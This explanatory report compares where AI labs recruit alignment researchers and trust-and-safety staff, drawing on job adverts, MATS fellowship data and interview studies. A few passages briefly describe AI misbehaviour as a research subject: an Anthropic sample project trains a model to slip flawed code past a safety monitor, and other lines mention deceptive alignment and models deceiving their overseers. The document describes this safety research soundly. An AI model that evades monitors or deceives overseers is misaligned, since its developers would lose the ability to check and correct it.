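# Where AI Labs Recruit Alignment Researchers and Trust-and-Safety Staff, and What Difference It Makes

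## The two jobs and the terms needed to compare them

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ two kinds of safety staff. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on detecting when they do not. They mainly study misalignment, meaning harm that comes from the system's own aims. Trust-and-safety staff set, enforce and improve the rules against harmful use of a product. They mainly deal with misuse, meaning harm that a person does with the system.

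Alignment researchers and trust-and-safety staff usually come to the labs from different places. They also tend to differ in outlook and vocabulary, including what they mean by "safety". It is hard to say how much their origins explain these differences, partly because the jobs are so unlike.

### A week in each job

Job adverts list the duties of a post but not the hours spent on each, so any "typical week" is a reconstruction. An alignment researcher's work consists mainly of experiments. In its advert *Researcher, Alignment*, OpenAI asks for someone who can take a vague question about a model's behaviour, turn it into a hypothesis, build a test, run it and decide what the evidence supports. Researchers do most of this in code. They might write the test on Monday, spend the middle of the week running it and finding out why the first results look wrong, and spend Friday on a draft paper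 or a talk to colleagues.

One sample project in Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is to train a language model to subvert the company's own safety techniques and see how well it does. For example, the technique might be a monitor, a second model that reads the first one's output and flags sabotage. The researcher would train the first model to slip flawed code past the monitor, count how many attempts succeed, repair the monitor, and train the first model again. The project involves no wrongdoing by users, and the system of most concern to the researcher may not exist yet, since Anthropic says the job focuses on "risks from powerful future systems".

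Trust-and-safety staff work case by case. OpenAI's *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist* describes a job that involves reviewing content and user behaviour, applying the company's policy, recording the evidence and reasons, and seeing urgent cases through to the end. The rota includes weekends. Between cases, the specialist searches the data for new patterns of abuse and proposes changes to the tools. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) describes a more managerial job, in which the analyst runs the review queue, trains the partners who review content, checks their work and writes the decision trees they follow. Anthropic warns applicants that they will regularly see explicit sexual material involving minors.

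For example, an automated filter might flag an account whose holder seems to be asking for sexual material about a child. The specialist reads the exchange, judges whether it breaks the policy, and decides or recommends what to do about the account. If the law may require a report, the specialist drafts one for the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and sends it through legal review. If the written policy does not settle the case, the people who write policy hear about it. OpenAI offers $158,400 to $220,000 a year for this job, before equity, and $295,000 to $500,000 for the alignment researcher's.

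Child safety is one part of trust-and-safety work. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Key Functions and Roles* lists policy writing, data science, engineering, legal work, responding to police requests and investigating abuse networks, among others. The analyst in OpenAI's *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst, Ads* designs the enforcement system for a new advertising business. Shulruff and Menking (2026) point out in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* that most people in the field are not content moderators, though outsiders usually picture them that way.

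### What the teams are called

Anthropic's team names separate the two jobs fairly clearly. Its research teams include Alignment, Interpretability, which studies how models work internally, and the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests what they can do. Its trust-and-safety team is called Safeguards, and its recruiting system lists the department as "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), this team writes the usage policy, tests models before release, runs the filters that check for violations, and closes accounts.

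OpenAI spreads both kinds of work over more units. Its Alignment team includes the group described in *Researcher, Alignment Science*. Safety Systems, a separate organisation responsible for making models safe to deploy, also recruits for alignment work, as in *Researcher, Misalignment Research*. For trust-and-safety work, OpenAI has a Trust & Safety department and an Intelligence & Investigations department, which looks into misuse and includes the child-safety specialists. Some analysts work in User Operations, which is part of the customer support organisation, as in *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response*.

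The reporting lines above these OpenAI teams changed in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relays a report of a July memo that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of VP of Research and Safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a later dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, at the end of July. The Financial Times reported that it had, which OpenAI denies. In both accounts, senior staff lead the work by subject, with separate leads for biological and cyber risks.

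Google DeepMind has its own alignment team, but trust and safety is handled by a department that serves all of Google. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe their AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) as the lab's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI with the full range of human abilities.) Google's Trust and Safety department also covers Search, Gmail and advertising. It has a group for Google DeepMind's products, and Google DeepMind's *Director, Trust and Safety, Trusted Experiences, DeepMind* (2026) advertises the job of leading that group.

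Some teams and posts combine the two jobs. Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team develops monitoring for both misuse and misalignment, and Anthropic counts safeguards research among the topics of Alignment Science. OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)* post pairs a trust-and-safety job title with a risk that alignment researchers have written about for decades. Google DeepMind's Gemini Safety team trains safe behaviour into Gemini, the company's main model, and its *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* post involves close work with the AGI safety researchers. A team's name is therefore an imperfect guide to which occupation a person belongs to, and a comparison of the two works best for people whose work falls clearly within one of them.

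### How the two occupations arose

Alignment research began as theoretical work on the dangers of AI, well before there were products to protect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and wrote about risks such as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds better versions of itself. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the paper that popularised the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016, when most academics still thought the subject fringe. From the early 2010s DeepMind, and later OpenAI, offered researchers more money, time and prestige for this work than universities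 could. Once a leading model needed over 100,000 specialised chips to train, many researchers concluded that they had to work at a company to study one.

Trust and safety, by contrast, was practised before it had a name. One chapter of *Trust, Safety, and the Internet We Share* presents the managers of early online communities as the original practitioners. As platforms grew, they employed more staff to deal with fraud, harassment and illegal content. According to Shulruff and Menking, people in the early years mostly came to these roles by accident. For a time, the work also had other names, such as "integrity work". The occupation now has its own body, the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), which had a curriculum by 2021, and in 2025 an international standard fixed the term "trust and safety". The occupation still requires no licence or particular degree. AI labs seem to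 have adopted the function largely unchanged, since their job adverts use the same titles and list the same experience requirements as those of a social network or a marketplace.

The alignment field also has its own communities and training programs. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and reducing catastrophic risk from AI is one of its main causes. The rationalist community, which formed around the forum LessWrong, is interested in clear reasoning and took an early interest in the dangers of advanced AI. Many alignment researchers still publish on the forum. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors and has become one of the largest routes into the field. Donors close to effective altruism fund much of this training, according to Transformer, which discloses that one of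 them, Coefficient Giving, is its own main funder.

### Selection and socialisation

A recruitment pipeline is the sequence of sources, training steps and filters through which people reach a job. An alignment researcher might go from a university course to a fellowship to a lab, and a trust-and-safety analyst from a support desk to a marketplace's policy team to a lab. A credential is anything an employer accepts as evidence of ability, such as a degree, a paper, a reference or years of casework. Some employers also use values screening, which means judging applicants by whether they share the organisation's aims or beliefs, as distinct from whether they can do the work.

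Two groups of staff may think differently because of selection or socialisation. Selection means that people who already differed applied or were chosen. Socialisation means that training, colleagues and daily work changed people after they joined.

Suppose someone asks a lab's twenty alignment researchers and twenty trust-and-safety staff which is the greater danger, the model or the people using it. Fifteen of the researchers and five of the trust-and-safety staff answer "the model". Selection would explain the gap if all forty already held these views on their first day, the researchers having come from a fellowship where everyone discussed rogue AI and the others from years of chasing fraudsters. Socialisation would explain it if each team started with ten people who feared the model more, and then five researchers came round to that view over two years of building experiments in which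 models deceive their overseers, while five trust-and-safety staff dropped it over two years of reading what users type. The survey result would be the same in either case.

If selection caused the gap, hiring from other places would narrow it, but if socialisation caused it, the new hires would drift apart too. Surveying the same people at hiring and again later would help distinguish the two explanations, unless the dissenters had quit in between. Their departure can make it look as if a team's members changed their views. What counts as selection by the AI lab may also be socialisation by a previous employer, so the answer depends on how far back one looks.

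### Whom the evidence describes

Nearly all systematic research on trust-and-safety staff concerns online platforms, above all social media and marketplaces, and little of it looks beyond content moderators. Shulruff and Menking, who interviewed 47 current and former professionals, found only three recent studies with a wider scope, based on 64, 20 and 19 interviews. By their account, only the study by Moran and colleagues explicitly drew on AI platforms, and it mixed them with gaming companies and marketplaces. Researchers disagree even on whom trust-and-safety professionals aim to protect. Denyer Willis, drawing on the 64 interviews, concluded that they focus mainly on protecting their companies, whereas Shulruff and Menking found people who wanted to protect users.

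These findings probably apply in part to AI labs, because the labs ask for this kind of experience. But lab staff mostly police what people ask of a model, rather than what people do to one another on a platform, so someone who moves from a marketplace to a lab brings habits formed on a somewhat different problem.

The best data for alignment come from fellowships such as MATS, which track their applicants and alumni. These data cover people on their way into the field, many of whom never work at an AI company, and omit lab researchers who came through a doctorate or an internal transfer.

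Few studies compare alignment researchers with trust-and-safety staff at the same lab. Researchers usually compare an applicant for an alignment fellowship with a trust-and-safety veteran from a social network, so they can't separate the effect of occupation from the effects of employer and career stage. Comparing one lab's job adverts for both roles avoids that problem, but adverts only show whom the lab says it wants, which may differ from whom it hires.

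## Where alignment researchers are hired from

Alignment researchers reach AI labs by three main routes: a doctorate in machine learning, the networks around effective altruism and the rationalist community, and research fellowships such as MATS. Many people take more than one. A doctoral student might hear about alignment from a student group, spend a summer as a fellow and join a lab before finishing the doctorate. Not all alignment researchers have machine-learning PhDs, though the degree seems more common among lab staff than among fellows.

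Some safety staff come from inside the labs. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. At the leading labs, jobs building safety techniques into live products went largely to existing engineers, who already knew the company's systems. Outsiders from fellowships had a better chance at research posts.

### The doctorate

On the academic route, a student takes a degree in a subject such as computer science or mathematics, joins a research group, publishes conference papers, and applies to a lab with those papers and a supervisor's reference. An older guide, *AI safety researcher career review*, lists the few places such a person could then aim for, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Its authors, who had already advised over 100 people, wrote that funding was plentiful, from academic grants and from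 donors such as Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), and that PhD students could get it too. The guide appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, so the academic route and the effective-altruist network overlapped even then.

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, runs an alternative to the PhD but still thinks many people should stay in academia and get one, because fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average. He was interviewed for *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that MATS sponsors and whose host has donated to MATS. There is also no shortage of interested students. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that AI safety has become a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students.

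Some of those students will leave early. One MATS alumnus said in 2024 that they planned to pause their PhD for the foreseeable future to join an alignment team at Anthropic.

### Courses, student groups and forums

Other people start with a worry about AI and get research training later. They typically encounter the concern in a student group or on LessWrong, take an introductory course, and meet others who share it. BlueDot Impact runs one of the main courses. Kidd advises anyone applying to MATS to take it or something similar, since some mentors will expect applicants to know what deceptive alignment is (a model behaving well in training so that it can pursue other aims later). Kidd says applications to BlueDot have been growing by around 370% a year, a rate that can't be sustained.

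The fellowships grew out of these networks. MATS began in late 2021 with about five participants, including Kidd. The organisers took nominations from the course that later became BlueDot's instead of holding open applications. Groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford started SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which matched students with advisers. Its first wave had 18 projects.

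Openings are still advertised through the same channels. ARENA, a machine-learning bootcamp for people entering AI safety, advertised its summer 2026 round in fairly narrow places, including the job board of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, because it wanted applicants who already knew something about the subject. Effective altruism's opportunities board lists OpenAI's Safety Fellowship and the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley. The Astra listing includes more engagement with effective altruism among the program's benefits.

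People outside the network can find all of these programs with a search engine, but only if they know to look. That may be changing, as MATS has started to sponsor podcasts and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and advertised its summer 2026 program on a mailing list for language-technology researchers.

### MATS

MATS, now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, ran its tenth cohort from June to August 2026 in Berkeley, London and online. It offered fellows a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and travel. Fellows usually settle on a project with a mentor in the first weeks, write a research plan, and present a poster at the end of the 12 weeks. About three-quarters then continue for another 6 to 12 months. According to MATS, continuing depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan and poster.

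MATS ran its first autumn cohort from 28 September to 4 December, as part of an expansion to three cohorts a year. It plans for at least 100 fellows in each cohort, according to its job advert *Program Talent Manager*.

The fullest account of who applies is MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application data dated 10 May 2026. One part of it, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, gives these figures for summer 2026:

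| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The largest cut, from 1,991 applicants to 804, was based mainly on scores from a language model and came before any mentor had looked at an application. Mentors then ranked fewer than a quarter of the applicants who reached them. The 63 who were ranked but got no offer went on a waiting list.

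Applicants could choose more than one research track. Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had chosen the empirical track, which involves running experiments on models, 36 had chosen theory, and 17 had chosen policy and strategy. MATS therefore mostly trains people for the kind of work that labs advertise as alignment.

The applicant pool has grown unevenly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort, 878 for the seventh and 2,210 for the tenth, including a few duplicates. Kidd puts the growth at a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year. The number of jobs has grown more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, or about 26% a year. Three MATS cohorts of 100 each year would total 300 people, half the 2025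 workforce, not counting other fellowships.

Applicants also became more educated between the sixth and ninth cohorts, with the share at doctoral level rising from 20% to 28% and the share at bachelor's level falling from 44% to 35%. The education figures for summer 2026 don't cover a quarter of applicants, so it is unclear whether the trend continued. MATS probably counts degrees in progress. It lists only 2% of earlier applicants as having no college education, whereas Kidd says a fifth of fellows don't yet have a bachelor's degree.

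Most MATS applicants are men, though by a smaller margin than before. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that women made up 31% of the summer 2026 applicants who gave their gender, compared with 24% in the seventh cohort. More than a third of the 2026 applicants did not give their gender. Mentors judged 8.3% of the men and 7.0% of the women good enough for a place, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In two of the three previous cohorts, the women's rate was slightly higher than the men's.

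### Other fellowships

The labs now run their own fellowships. Anthropic planned its program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, but more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on a question that an Anthropic researcher has proposed, with about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic requires no PhD, published papers or machine learning experience. Over 35% of past fellows have gone on to work full-time on AI safety at the company, so the fellowship also serves as a long job trial. Kidd believes the program accepts only about 2% of applicants.

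OpenAI has announced a newer equivalent, a pilot fellowship to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). It offers a stipend, computing support and mentors from the company. Applicants must supply referees, and fellows do not get access to OpenAI's internal systems. They can work remotely or from Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley.

Constellation also runs its own five-month, in-person program, the *Astra Fellowship*. It offers fellows $8,400 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for computing to those doing empirical research. Three of the 11 mentors it lists for that research work at OpenAI or Anthropic.

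Researchers often do SPAR or ARENA earlier in their careers. SPAR is part-time and remote. In spring 2026 it offered over 130 three-month projects, some of them open to people with no research experience. ARENA teaches engineering skills in London over four or five weeks. Of the 571 people who applied to its summer 2026 round, 26 finished it, and ARENA ran another round in October and November. It lists MATS first among the places its alumni have gone next.

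### From a first course to a lab offer

Suppose Leah is in the last year of a mathematics degree in Leeds when a friend takes her to the university's AI safety group. She takes a BlueDot course that autumn and starts reading LessWrong. In February she joins a SPAR project and spends her evenings testing whether one small language model can detect when another is lying. Her mentor, a doctoral student, helps her post the results online. She applies to MATS in June and is rejected at the automated scoring stage.

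Leah takes a job as a software engineer. The next summer she uses unpaid leave to attend ARENA, where she meets researchers from the organisations that share the building. One of them later agrees to be her referee. Her second application to MATS succeeds, which is a fairly common pattern. MATS found that returning applicants do better than newcomers, mostly because more of them clear the early stages.

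This time, Leah's mentor works at a lab. In twelve weeks she produces a rough result and a poster, which she turns into a paper during a six-month extension. When the mentor's team has a vacancy, the mentor can tell the hiring manager how fast she runs experiments and how she takes bad news about them. She gets an offer three and a half years after her first meeting in Leeds, with a bachelor's degree, one serious paper and a reference from a member of the team.

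Someone with a PhD and a few well-known papers could skip nearly all of this. Many who start as Leah did will drop out along the way, since 94% of MATS applicants in summer 2026 got no offer.

### What becomes of the fellows

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control, which means limiting the damage a misaligned model could do. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The survey did not separate labs from non-profits, so the share at labs must have been lower than 49%, by an unknown amount.

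Over half of the alumni did not reply, and people who have left a field are probably less likely to fill in its surveys. If none of the missing alumni worked on alignment, the true share would be about 36% instead of 78%. If they all did, it would be about 90%. A 2025 survey with 123 respondents has the same problem. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer it, and treats its results as an upper bound.

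In 2026 MATS has been telling applicants that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In its mailing-list notice, MATS limits the figure to those who finished before 2025. The figure may be more reliable than the surveys, because MATS said in 2024 that it was also researching where each alumnus had ended up. But the 80% includes people at non-profits and, as Kidd explains, independent researchers living on grants, so it is a poor guide to the chance of a job at Anthropic or OpenAI. Constellation claims a similar result for Astra's first cohort, over 80%, and LASR Labs, a London program, claims 90%.

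High placement rates also don't show that a fellowship got people their jobs. Six of ARENA's 26 summer participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up by the end of the course, but all six had received their offers before it began. Selective programs choose people who were likely to find work anyway. However, among the MATS alumni of 2024 whose job applications had got past a first interview, only 8% said the program had contributed nothing to their progress.

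### How many have a PhD in machine learning?

Kidd says that about 15% of MATS fellows already have a PhD, in any subject, and that the median fellow is 27. ARENA's summer cohort was its most academic so far, with 12 of 26 participants holding or pursuing doctorates. But their expertise included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and many came to learn the machine learning they lacked.

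The most useful figures on lab staff come from Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, which reports that about half of the company's technical staff have PhDs and about half had no machine-learning experience before they joined. At most about half can therefore have arrived with a doctorate in machine learning. If PhD holders were as likely as other staff to be new to the subject, the share would be closer to a quarter.

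These figures cover everyone in a technical job, including people who build products or train models, so the figures for alignment teams alone could be higher or lower. Comparable numbers for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are hard to find. Doctorates seem to be much more common among Anthropic's technical staff than among MATS fellows. This may be partly because of age, since some fellows will go back and finish a PhD, and partly because labs hire established researchers directly, without any fellowship. People coming into the field are probably better described as quantitative researchers, quite often without a PhD, than as machine-learning PhDs.

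### Money and acquaintance in Berkeley and London

Coefficient Giving, one of the donors behind much of this training, put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer. MATS credits Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy with making its upcoming programs possible. Coefficient Giving's staff also make up 13 of the 34 listed mentors in Astra's strategy and governance stream, which trains people more for policy work than for alignment research. One organisation can therefore pay for a fellow's training, supply the mentor and later fund the fellow's own project.

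The programs are also close together. MATS has its main base in Berkeley. Constellation is also based there, and its centre, 13 miles from San Francisco, receives over 300 visitors a week. In London, Apollo Research, BlueDot, ARENA, LASR Labs and Pivotal (a nine-week fellowship with about 25 places) share an office, the London Initiative for Safe AI. ARENA's participants repeatedly said they learned most about the field at the shared lunches and dinners there. Two of the hiring processes they were going through by the end of the summer came directly from being in the building.

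Knowing a candidate matters this much partly because labs and non-profits have too few senior people to supervise juniors, and a bad hire wastes their time. The managers MATS interviewed in 2025 trusted having worked with someone, or a strong recommendation from a colleague they knew, more than degrees, interviews or even publications. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been hiring for a small team, told Transformer that taking on someone familiar was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. In the 2024 survey, 63% of MATS alumni had met a research collaborator through the program. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference, compared with 32 who mentioned skills.

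The ties are often also personal. Transformer found that almost any safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, former colleagues or partners at a leading lab or in the same office. Critics of the field's insularity see this as a weakness. Nobody seems to have measured how much such ties raise a person's chance of being hired, compared with an equally able outsider.

The fellowships bring in outsiders. Roughly half of MATS fellows come from outside the United States, and the program's first application form takes an hour or two. But most of the programs expect people to spend two or three months in Berkeley or London. MATS prefers fellows to attend its autumn program in person and considers remote places only for exceptional candidates. People who can't move for a few months may be limited to SPAR, which is remote, and have fewer chances to meet the people who hire.

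## Where trust-and-safety staff are hired from

Most trust-and-safety staff learned the work in another job, not on a fellowship. They come mainly from moderation and customer support, law and policy, investigations and intelligence, civil society, and product or engineering teams. AI labs seem to recruit from the same places.

The interview study by Shulruff and Menking gives the fullest account of who trust-and-safety staff are. They interviewed 47 people between June 2023 and July 2024 for a project on the history of the field, finding some at in-person events and others through referrals. Thirty were women (64%, about twice their share of recent MATS applicants), 16 were men and one was nonbinary. Thirty-four people (72%) had at least ten years' experience, and most were or had been managers or directors.

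### Few of them are lawyers

It is easy to picture trust and safety as a branch of law, since the staff write rules, weigh evidence and impose penalties. Writers have called them judges, governors and reluctant sheriffs, as well as janitors. But law came only fourth among the subjects that Shulruff and Menking's interviewees had studied. The interview questions did not cover education, so these figures describe the 27 people who brought it up themselves:

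| Field of study | People | Share of the 27 | Share of all 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 8 | 30% | 17% |
| Social work or psychology | 6 | 22% | 13% |
| Computer science | 5 | 19% | 11% |
| Law | 4 | 15% | 9% |
| Humanities | 2 | 7% | 4% |
| Media or communications | 2 | 7% | 4% |

If the other 20 had studied law at the same rate, the whole sample would include about seven law graduates. Law graduates would be a majority only if all 20 had studied law, which is hard to believe because the interviewers asked how people had come to the field, and someone with a law degree would probably have mentioned it. Only two of the 47 held or had held a legal role.

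According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association, lawyers answer demands from regulators and governments and advise on the legal risks of new products, while a compliance team checks requests from the police. Content policy teams write most of the rules, which must reconcile the law with the company's values and with what users will put up with. A political science degree is arguably as good a preparation for that work as a law degree.

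Policy work also requires regional knowledge and tact. One interviewee, Diaa (all names are pseudonyms), described companies bringing in people with regional expertise who could spot what would cause trouble in a given market. Noah looks for diplomatic skills when hiring because staff spend so much time negotiating with other teams. Heather compared the job to journalism because both involve holding several conflicting points of view in mind at once.

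The percentages make the sample look more representative than it is. Three-quarters of the interviewees lived in North America. People who attend the same events and recommend one another probably have similar careers. All but two still worked in tech, in trust and safety or a related field, so someone who moderated for two years and then left the industry was unlikely to be included. The interviews also ended in July 2024, and the published tables don't separate AI companies from other employers. It is fairly safe to conclude that lawyers are a minority among experienced platform staff, but this is only a reasonable guess for AI labs.

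TSPA's *2024 T&S Professionals Global Compensation Report* is a larger survey, with over 500 respondents in more than 30 countries. It is mainly about pay, though it also covers benefits and working conditions, so it is more useful for comparing pay across regions and roles than for tracing where staff came from. The next round, the *Global Compensation Survey for T&S Professionals*, closed on 20 September 2026. Menking led the first pay survey and co-wrote the interview study, so the two may draw on some of the same professional networks.

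### From single cases to policy

Thirteen of the 47 interviewees had been content moderators, and seven had worked in customer support. Some had also run or moderated online communities as volunteers. People from these jobs know the kinds of cases that come up, and someone who has answered a few thousand complaints has a good idea which rules users misunderstand and which ones abusers have learned to get around.

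Moderators often advance through operations, the department that runs day-to-day moderation, trains reviewers, checks the quality of decisions and manages the response to a crisis. A moderator can start by checking colleagues' decisions, go on to train new staff, and later manage a team or move to writing policy. Eleven of the interviewees had worked in operations, but only three still did. Among all the interviewees, 18 were now directors, 12 were managers and 13 worked in policy, with some people counted more than once.

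Alex felt she had more influence after moving from a front-line role into policy. She looked at hundreds of accounts or violent posts and decided what should happen to all of them, rather than dealing with one at a time. Enise moved on partly because seeing explicit images every day had worn her down. Josh, who dealt with Islamic State execution videos around 2014 and 2015, says he now sees very little harmful material. Promotion therefore tends to take people away from the content they learned the job from.

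Moving from moderation to policy is probably easiest at a young company, where one person may both handle complaints and draft rules. As the company grows, it divides this work into specialist jobs, and a moderator who wants to write policy has to compete with people who already do it full-time.

Where staff are based also affects their careers. Seema told Shulruff and Menking that India and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region had few senior leaders, and that people there made few of the decisions. Even when they worked late, their hours overlapped with those of American colleagues for only three or four hours a day. She thought they had to work almost twice as hard to get the same career opportunities. The study interviewed mainly people in North America, so it probably understates this problem.

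### Outsourced moderators

Many of the people who review content work for outside vendors rather than the platform, often for low pay and with quotas and accuracy targets to meet. Studies by Tarleton Gillespie and Sarah Roberts, which Shulruff and Menking review, found that these conditions worsened the effects of disturbing material.

Outsourced moderators seldom share a career ladder with the platform's own staff. The platform's operations team manages the relationship with the vendor, and the Trust & Safety Professional Association lists "Vendor Manager" as a typical operations job. The platform employee who knows a moderator's work best is therefore a client of the moderator's employer and usually can't promote them. A good moderator may become a team leader at the vendor, but has to apply from outside to join the platform.

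Only three of the 47 interviewees were listed as having worked for a vendor, compared with 13 who had been moderators, so most of those moderators seem to have worked directly for a platform. Nearly three-quarters of the sample had entered the field by 2014, and interviewees described more outsourcing and automation since then. People starting now may find it much harder to move from reviewing content into management, as today's directors did, because fewer entry-level jobs are at the platforms themselves.

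AI labs may be repeating the pattern. For example, if the partners who review child-safety content for Anthropic are vendors, their reviewers may get to know Claude's users very well without improving their chances of being hired by the company.

### Investigators, advocates and engineers

Nine of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees mentioned working in another sector before trust and safety. Five came from civil society, two from law enforcement or national security, one from academia and one from government. The interviewers did not ask about earlier jobs, so the actual numbers may be higher.

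Investigators look for the people behind an abusive post or account. While a moderator might remove a fake investment advert and move on, an investigator would ask who paid for it, which other accounts used the same card, and whether the group behind it had already moved to another platform. Police and intelligence work teaches people to follow such links and to keep evidence that a court could use. Four interviewees worked in investigations at the time, and two had done so before.

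People from civil society often know the problem from the victim's side. The US District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), describes several civil society organisations, including HateAid, a German non-profit that helps targets of online abuse get posts removed and take legal action. Someone who has spent years doing this work knows how a reporting form looks to a frightened person and how often nothing happens after they submit it.

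Some places where people could learn trust-and-safety work have closed. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university program that studied disinformation, faced private lawsuits, a subpoena from a House subcommittee and broad demands for documents. According to the court, it lost its funding and leadership under that pressure and eventually wound down. Platforms and labs can still hire its former staff, but it no longer trains new people.

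Engineers and product managers build the systems everyone else uses, such as reporting forms, review tools and models that detect violations. They are valuable because many kinds of abuse are too widespread to handle by hand. When Josh's team took down an Islamic State video, someone would upload it again. The engineers were asked for a tool that could find every copy of a video so that the team could remove them all at once. Josh thought even a thousand people could not have caught every copy.

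Six interviewees had product roles at the time, and only one was listed as an engineer. The study probably undercounts engineers, because someone who spends two years on spam filters may think of themselves as a software engineer and never go to a trust-and-safety event.

### From platforms to AI labs

In late 2022 and 2023, Twitter, Meta and other technology companies laid off large numbers of staff and made deep cuts to their trust-and-safety teams. Carolyn, one of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees, said that layoffs affected every department but that hers was usually "really gutted", and that this hurt both users and morale. The professionals Moran and colleagues interviewed about this period also described insecure jobs and pressure at work.

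OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of these cuts. The labs therefore began to need people who could police a mass-market product just as many experienced people were looking for work. A fair number probably moved from the platforms to the labs, but there is no good count. Seven of the 47 interviewees were working as consultants, and only one had done so in an earlier role. Some may have turned to consulting after losing a platform job.

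Some people did move from platforms to AI labs, though not always because of a layoff. Dave Willner, who led trust and safety at OpenAI from 2022 to 2023, had worked on content policy at Facebook in its early years and then at Airbnb. Ben Nimmo joined OpenAI in 2024 to investigate misuse of its models. He had been a journalist and a NATO press officer before investigating online influence campaigns at the research company Graphika and at Meta. Both came from policy or investigative work rather than machine-learning research.

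Chatbot companies particularly need investigators. In February 2026, the Canadian government threatened to intervene after OpenAI disclosed that it had not told the authorities about a user it had banned, who later carried out a deadly school shooting. Judging whether a user is dangerous enough to report to the police is much harder than the routine decision to close an account, and someone with years of experience in threat investigations or police liaison is better placed to do it.

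Labs can also buy specialist knowledge without hiring anyone. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) describes ThroughLine, a New Zealand start-up founded by Elliot Taylor, a former youth worker. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have contracted it to help users at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. When the AI detects signs of a crisis, it routes the user to ThroughLine, which finds a suitable service from a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries.

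In April 2026 ThroughLine was exploring a similar service for people who show signs of violent extremism. It would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services. The Christchurch Call, an initiative against online hate formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand, would give guidance. Taylor had not set a date for the service.

The counter-extremism specialists in this case work for the contractor and its partners, not the labs, so the case is poor evidence of a hiring drive. The labs may also employ such people directly, as platforms do, but it is hard to say how many. Buying the service is probably cheaper for a lab than building a team for each kind of crisis, but it also means that some of the people who know most about vulnerable users don't work alongside the people who write the rules.

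### Security staff from the CIA and FBI

Some former intelligence officers at AI labs work outside trust and safety. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

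Security staff protect the company from spies. They decide who can enter which part of a building, vet new employees and watch for insiders who might leak secrets. Anthropic has warned investors that people apply for its jobs under false identities. Trust-and-safety investigators, by contrast, look into what customers do with the product.

A former FBI agent could do either job, so a CV alone doesn't show which one a lab hired them for. Counting every former intelligence officer at a lab would overstate how many work in trust and safety.

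### US visa restrictions

Foreign applicants with trust-and-safety experience have recently faced a visa obstacle in the United States. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials whom the government considered responsible for censoring Americans. On 2 December a State Department cable to all US missions extended the policy to applicants for the H-1B, a skilled-worker visa that technology companies use heavily.

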